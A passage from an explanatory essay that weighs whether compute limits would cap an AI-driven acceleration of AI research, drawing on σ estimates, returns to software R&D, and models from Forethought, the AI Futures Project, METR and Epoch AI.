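The interviewers summarise the range as 2 to 20 times. With a weight of 0.55 on labour, a pace of 2 corresponds to a σ of about 0.46 and a pace of 20 to about 0.88. The power law would give a pace of 42, so all five estimates seem to imply a ceiling. But the calculation assumes that 30 copies do 30 times as much useful work. If they duplicated one another's work so often that they were worth only five or six people, the power law would give about 16, and an estimate of 10 or 20 would no longer point to a σ clearly below 1.

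The researchers disagreed most about how much more they could get out of each experiment with extra labour. Their estimated gains ranged from 5% to tenfold for running experiments at a smaller scale, and from 5% to fivefold for avoiding every bug. One thought that choosing experiments almost perfectly would be little better than what competent researchers already do. Several noted that coding time often limits small experiments, so faster coding would allow many more of them. Their value would depend on whether the results carried over to larger models.

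The interviewers spoke to only five people, all from their own networks, and think the group leans towards those who expect rapid progress. The interviews also took place before anyone had worked with capable coding agents. Someone who has since seen agents clear a backlog of experiments, or add to one, would have much better grounds for an estimate.

### Intelligence and physical inputs in the wider economy

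In *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, Kording and Marinescu (2025) extend the argument from AI labs to the whole economy. They divide production into a physical part and an intelligence part, which consists of anything people could do remotely. Intelligence makes the actions of physical things such as arms, trucks and machines less wasteful, so more of it adds nothing once no waste is left. For example, a better controller can reduce scrap in a car factory, but the machines still have a maximum speed.

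Kording and Marinescu express this as a CES function of the two parts. They take σ from Oberfield and Raval's manufacturing study, and Epoch AI's researchers took their value of 0.7 from an earlier version of the same study. With σ at 0.7 and equal weights, unlimited intelligence could raise output about fivefold while physical inputs stayed fixed. Output levels off in the model because σ is set below 1, as Kording and Marinescu acknowledge, so the case for a ceiling depends on their evidence that σ is below 1.

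Much of that evidence shows diminishing returns but not a ceiling. They cite research showing that output per scientist fell by 8% to 10% a year as the number of scientists rose. Output per scientist can fall because ideas get harder to find, even if adding scientists would still speed up discovery. They also note that computers and the internet never added more than about one percentage point to annual economic growth, but this doesn't show what far more capable machines would do. Their figures on chatbots, including time savings of around 3% in Denmark, predate today's agents.

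The idea fits AI research less well than it fits car-making. Chips are the physical input to AI research, and Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year, while physical capital in the United States grows by around 3%. Kording and Marinescu themselves observe that patents in computing and electronics have become more innovative since the 1980s, against the general trend, and suggest that intelligence may yield better returns when used to produce more intelligence.

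### Measuring σ by experiment

A lab could measure σ by varying labour and compute separately instead of waiting for prices to change. Ho and Whitfill propose giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how much they improve their algorithms. They also suggest testing systematically how well improvements found on small models carry over to large ones. Whitfill and Wu announced plans in 2025 to estimate σ with randomised trials.

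No results appear to be public from a trial in which a lab gives its teams random amounts of both labour and compute. In September 2026 Cunningham and colleagues still listed this experiment among the data they would like to have, along with two cheaper substitutes. One would vary the number of AI agents instead of people. The other, the cheapest, would ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with twice both.

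The survey would probably need to include multiples larger than two. The next table gives the predicted pace of research for each curve, with the same weights as before.

| Change | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2x labour | 1.38 | 1.46 |
| 2x compute | 1.29 | 1.37 |
| 16x labour | 2.06 | 4.59 |
| 16x compute | 1.73 | 3.48 |

No manager could reliably distinguish a gain of 38% from one of 46%. A question about 16 times the labour would separate the curves clearly, but managers would have no experience to base an answer on. Agents make it more practical to run the experiment, since a lab can give one team 16 times as many agents for a month without hiring anyone. Doubling both labour and compute provides a check on the model, because progress should then exactly double under the CES formula. If it rose by less, the teams would be duplicating work, and the lab could mistake that loss for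 a shortage of chips.

A university could afford an experiment on small models, but that experiment could not show whether research needs near-frontier experiments, the point on which Whitfill and Wu's two estimates differ. Ho and Whitfill point out that testing this would require enough compute for a frontier training run.

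## What the choice of curve does to forecasts

Many forecasts of AI progress depend on a feedback loop in which better AI supplies more research labour and the extra research produces better AI. Each round adds labour but also uses up some of the easier ideas, so the loop can speed up or die away. The returns curve determines which happens, and small differences between curves add up over many rounds.

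### Rounds of the feedback loop

Forecasters often summarise the loop with a number called r, the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of research effort. Software efficiency is the amount of AI work a lab gets from a given amount of computing power. Suppose AI does all the research and the number of chips stays fixed. Each time efficiency doubles, the lab can run twice as many AI researchers. If r is above 1, the extra researchers more than make up for ideas getting harder to find, so each doubling takes less time than the last, while if r is below 1, each doubling takes longer.

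Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) gives a formula for the length of each doubling as a multiple of the one before:

2^(p·(1/r − 1))

Here p measures how much extra labour speeds up research at any one moment. In the table, p is 0.5, so doubling the labour makes research 1.41 times as fast. The first doubling of software efficiency is assumed to take 30 days. In the last column, r falls by 0.06 with each doubling of efficiency and reaches zero after 20 doublings, when software is about a million times as efficient as at the start and cannot improve further.

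| Days taken by | r = 2 | r = 1.2 | r = 0.8 | r falling from 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st doubling | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| 5th doubling | 15 | 24 | 42 | 26 |
| 9th doubling | 7.5 | 19 | 60 | 33 |
| 13th doubling | 3.8 | 15 | 85 | 76 |
| 17th doubling | 1.9 | 12 | 120 | 738 |
| First ten together | 155 | 235 | 457 | 292 |

At r = 2, the formula gives infinitely many doublings within 189 days, so a realistic model needs a limit. The limit in the last column makes the first ten doublings take only a quarter longer than with r fixed at 1.2, but the 17th takes two years instead of 12 days.

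A shortage of compute also lowers r as labour grows. With the CES function and weights used earlier for labour and compute, an r that starts at 1.2 falls below 1 once labour has grown 1.4-fold if σ = 0.5, or sixfold if σ = 0.83. An r that starts at 2 falls below 1 once labour has grown 3.2-fold or about 300-fold, respectively. Under a power law (σ = 1), a shortage of compute does not lower r.

### Estimates of r

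The best data come from Stockfish, an open-source chess program whose developers test each proposed change and estimate how much it improves play. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* uses these records to estimate r at 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. The resulting 95% interval, about 0.54 to 1.12, includes values of r at which the loop speeds up and values at which it slows down.

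Epoch AI's median estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning and two kinds of mathematical problem-solving software are above 1, but none is statistically distinguishable from 1. Each relies on a single average growth rate and a count of published authors, and Epoch AI gives more weight to the chess result. It also cites an estimate of 0.32 for the whole American economy, so returns in software may be unusually high.

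Even the chess figure may be too high for a lab whose chips are fixed, because it is based on counting tests as research effort, and tests need computing power as well as programmers. If labour has an exponent of 0.55, as in Greenblatt's formula, r for labour alone would be only about 0.46. But better software can make each AI researcher more capable as well as reduce the computing power it needs, which raises r.

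Forethought adjusts for both effects and settles on a range from 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2. It then simulates a lab where AI has just taken over all the research. In the simulation, compute stays fixed and software progress immediately becomes 2 to 32 times as fast, with a median of 8. Forethought estimates a 60% chance that the lab would make at least three years of AI progress, at the recent rate, within one year, and a 20% chance that it would make at least ten.

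The initial jump contributes much of that gain even if r is below 1. Forethought puts the recent doubling time of software efficiency at three months, so ten doublings would normally take two and a half years. In the table, the first doubling takes a third of the usual three months, and all ten take 15 months at r = 0.8.

The simulation uses a power law for labour and compute, so its only ceiling is the limit on how efficient AI software can become. Forethought places that limit 6 to 16 orders of magnitude away and says the range involves a fair amount of guesswork. Progress would slow down earlier if compute also imposed a ceiling, and later if compute kept growing.

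### Ceilings in the AI Futures Project's model

The AI Futures Project published a more detailed model in December 2025. In this model, the share of coding tasks that AI can do follows a logistic curve as effective compute (training compute multiplied by software efficiency) grows. The model then combines human and AI coding labour, adds compute for experiments, and multiplies the result by research taste, meaning skill at choosing and interpreting experiments. The table shows where these steps impose a ceiling.

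| Part of the model | Curve | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Share of coding tasks AI can do | Logistic | None short of full automation |
| Different coding tasks combined | CES, σ about 0.33 | Only while some tasks still need people |
| More coders working in parallel | Square root | None |
| Coding labour combined with compute | CES, σ about 0.87 | 2 to 201 times the pace (90% interval) |
| Research taste | Multiplies the result | Only distant limits |

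The square root sharply reduces the gains from adding coders in parallel, but it doesn't cap them. Having 100 times as many coders counts the same as having coders work ten times as fast. The logistic curve doesn't cap the gains either, because the maximum share of coding tasks AI can do is set at 105% by default. Once AI is capable enough, it can therefore do every coding task, and people stop being a bottleneck.

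After that, the ceiling set by compute makes extra coding labour less and less useful, and the pace of progress depends mainly on research taste. With the values chosen by Eli Lifland, one of the model's developers, better taste alone would make each doubling of AI's speed-up of research come sooner than the last in 38% of simulations. In the median case, each doubling would take 20% longer than the one before. Growing compute and better coding also add to progress, so the doublings can come faster than they would from taste alone.

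Only some of the model's values come from data, and many of the others are guesses. The Project links effective compute to coding ability by extrapolating METR's time horizons, and it checked its assumptions about research taste with a survey that got 12 responses. The ceiling on coding labour is very uncertain, with an interval from 2 to 201.

How time horizons are extrapolated has a particularly large effect on the forecast. According to METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), changing how quickly successive doublings of the horizon get easier can move the predicted date of full coding automation from 2028 to 2049. The horizon required for full automation is also uncertain. In early 2026 the AI Futures Project reported that Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its forecasters, had cut his estimate of this horizon from three years to one after seeing Claude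 Opus 4.6.

Assumptions about returns have a smaller but considerable effect. In 2025 the Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and soon becomes superintelligent. The new model put the median date for a superhuman coder about five years later than the model behind that scenario. The Project attributed about two of those years to a smaller estimated effect from early automation, partly because the old model had not properly allowed for diminishing returns. It attributed another year to including compute for experiments, and the rest to slower growth in inputs and revised estimates of other values.

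### A logistic and Amdahl's law without a ceiling

Thomas Kwa's simpler model, described in the same METR note, has 8 parameters instead of 33. The share of research tasks that AI can do, f, again follows a logistic curve, but its ceiling is 100%, which it approaches without reaching. Tasks in this model cannot substitute for one another, so the gain in labour follows Amdahl's law and equals 1/(1 − f). That is 2x when AI does half the tasks and 100x when it does 99%.

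Both parts of this calculation level off when considered separately, but together they don't. Substituting the logistic into Amdahl's law gives

gain in labour = 1 + (E / E₅₀)^v

where E is effective compute, E₅₀ is the level at which AI can do half the tasks, and v measures how fast automation spreads. At high levels this is a power law. Once AI does most of the work, each further gain in capability automates a constant fraction of what remains, and Amdahl's ceiling keeps rising.

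The result depends on the logistic levelling off at 100% automation. If automation stopped at 90% because people still had to do the last tenth of the work, labour could never exceed 10 times its original level. In Kwa's model, labour has an exponent of roughly 0.1 to 0.35, so this would speed up research by at most 1.2 to 2.2 times. Data from the early part of a logistic cannot show where it will level off, so they cannot distinguish a 90% ceiling from a 100% one.

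The median simulation reaches 99% automation in 2032. Even then, the hundredfold gain in labour makes research only 1.6 to 5 times as fast. Kwa still expects research output to be 300 to 3,000 times its present level by 2035, with more of that growth coming from compute than from labour. The forecast therefore relies heavily on chip supply, which Kwa assumes will grow 2.6-fold a year until 2029 and more slowly after that.

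The date depends most on how fast automation spreads and how quickly software gets harder to improve. Going from 50% to 99% automation takes about a thousandfold increase in effective compute with the most optimistic value of v, and a 240-million-fold increase with the most pessimistic. The relative weight of labour and compute hardly changes the date. METR also reports that their ratio shifts only 10- to 100-fold in the period that matters, so replacing the power law with a mild ceiling would have little effect, except in the fastest simulations.

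### Whether *AI 2027* ignores Amdahl's law

*AI 2027* estimated that a superhuman coder would make AI research 5 times as fast, a superhuman AI researcher 25 times, and later systems 250 and then 2,000 times. In an online discussion of the scenario, a critic objected that Amdahl's law rules out the largest of these speed-ups. Suppose research consists of 200 activities, each at least 0.1% of the work, and AI is far better than people at most of them but no better at ten. Those ten make up at least 1% of the work, so research can be at most 100 times as fast.

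One reply was that a superhuman AI researcher must, by definition, be able to do everything the best human researcher does, including the tasks that would otherwise be bottlenecks. If it also thinks 30 times as fast, it can do the last ten activities 30 times as fast even if it is no more skilled at them than a person. The limit then rises from 100 to 3,000. This reasoning applies to activities that consist of thinking or writing code. It doesn't apply to a training run that takes a month, so the argument shifts from human bottlenecks to compute.

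Another reply was that AI might be especially good at the steps people find slowest. Suppose 199 activities take people a year each and one takes a century, all in parallel. An AI that is half as fast as people at the 199 but a hundred times as fast at the last one would finish in two years. The critic answered that nobody had identified such a step in AI research. That is a fair objection to the example, but the reply shows that the step that limits people today need not be the one that limits AI in the future.

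The critic also argued that speed and numbers help little where AI lacks competence. Many fast agents that choose poor experiments may still need people to choose for them. Defenders of the scenario accepted that this could happen, but only before AI reached the level of a superhuman researcher. Both sides therefore largely agreed that the dispute was about how long it would take to reach that level. Under Amdahl's law, progress before full automation is slower than the headline speed-ups suggest, but the law is less useful for predicting what happens afterwards.

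### Extrapolations from the measured acceleration

METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled led several forecasters to move their dates earlier. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast. Even the AI Futures Project's most aggressive forecast from August had given a speed-up of this size less than a 4% chance of happening by November. When they kept only the simulations that matched the speed-up, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher became February 2027. Adding an estimate that the speed-up had been 1.2x in May moved the forecast later, because many of the remaining simulations had assumed faster growth.

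This filtering uses a single point on the curve. It discards simulations whose ceiling is too low for a speed-up of 1.7x, but it barely distinguishes a ceiling of 5 from one of 100. Lifland and colleagues also could not work out why their model had been wrong, which is a reason to distrust its more precise dates.

However, their forecasts do not depend entirely on further acceleration. Extending the recent improvement in research taste in a straight line gives a superhuman researcher by July or September 2027, and extending the trend in staff-reported uplift exponentially gives one by mid-2028. A ceiling that kept progress from speeding up would leave the straight-line forecast unchanged, but it would matter much more for what happened after that date.

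Cotra estimates a tenfold labour uplift, a figure that depends on METR's data and a power law. If better models keep raising the uplift and faster progress follows, the acceleration compounds and leads to superintelligence within a year. Cotra calls this extrapolated result naive.

With a ceiling, progress would stop rising with labour, even if METR's measurement is right and labour keeps growing. The table shows how fast algorithms would improve, compared with the pace before AI, if labour and compute had equal weights and compute grew only at its usual rate.

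| Labour uplift | Power law (σ = 1) | σ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 10x | 3.2 | 2.4 |
| 100x | 10 | 3.7 |
| 1,000x | 32 | 4.5 |
| No limit | no ceiling | 5.0 |

The two curves are fairly close at today's estimated uplift. Cotra's calculation requires algorithms to be improving 2 to 3 times as fast as before, and both curves can produce that. A further hundredfold increase in labour multiplies the pace by ten under the power law but less than doubles it at σ = 0.7. Because algorithms account for only half to two-thirds of overall progress in this calculation, the ceiling of 5.0 means that AI as a whole could improve at most 3 to 3.7 times as fast as it used to. A decade of progress at the old rate would then take about three years, which is very fast but not an explosion.

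In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) moved strongly towards expecting full automation soon, but only moderately towards expecting progress to keep accelerating afterwards. METR's result counts against the view that more labour barely helps without faster growth in compute. It doesn't test the more moderate view that compute caps the speed-up at several times today's pace, which Davidson finds more plausible.

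### The condition for self-sustaining acceleration

In Cunningham and colleagues' model, AI progress accelerates without any growth in staff or chips only if each improvement in AI raises research effort enough to produce a larger improvement next time. They estimate this threshold with Epoch AI's capabilities index. Doubling the efficiency of AI algorithms adds about 4.5 points to the index, and historically each doubling of research effort has coincided with about one doubling of efficiency. Progress therefore sustains itself only if a 4.5-point gain doubles research effort, which is an increase of roughly 15% per point.

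Their rough estimate of the actual figure is 9%. It comes from the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported in the spring, spread over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8. They point out that this is probably too high, partly because labour is only one input to research. With an exponent of 0.55 for labour, the figure falls to about 5%.

But an average over 16 points can hide a recent rise in the return per point. By October, Anthropic's staff estimated their uplift at 12x. Labour would have grown by 15% per point between the two polls only if the company's models had gained just seven or eight points. They probably gained more, although Anthropic's internal index is not directly comparable with Epoch AI's. Cunningham and colleagues think the return per point has been increasing and do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

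In a July note on the paper (METR, 2026), Whitfill and Cunningham call the calculation very loose and a first draft. They list several ways an acceleration could fade, including shortages of data or compute, but do not find the evidence for any of them overwhelming.

Acceleration could also be temporary or narrow. If AI improves only some of the algorithms used in training, progress may speed up until the others become the bottleneck. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt. AI might also get rapidly better at tasks with checkable answers, including optimising its own algorithms, while its wider economic usefulness grows much more slowly. Performance on a benchmark of programming tasks would then grow explosively, with little effect on economic output.

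Some new algorithms may also work only at large scale. In an extreme version of this idea, capability equals training compute multiplied by the smaller of algorithmic efficiency and training compute. If training compute is fixed, better algorithms help only until their efficiency matches it. More chips would raise that ceiling, and revenue from better AI can help pay for them. This economic loop is slower than the software loop because companies must earn or borrow money and build data centres, but it could restart progress after the software loop stalls.

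The effect of Trammell's limit on parallel research depends on how fast that limit rises. If methods for coordinating AI researchers improve as fast as their effective number grows, the usual forecasts still hold. If the methods improve more slowly than that but faster than technology as a whole, an explosion still happens but takes longer. If they improve only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automating research may raise the growth rate once, but not indefinitely. Past data on r cannot show which of these will happen, because human research teams never grew fast enough to test the limit.
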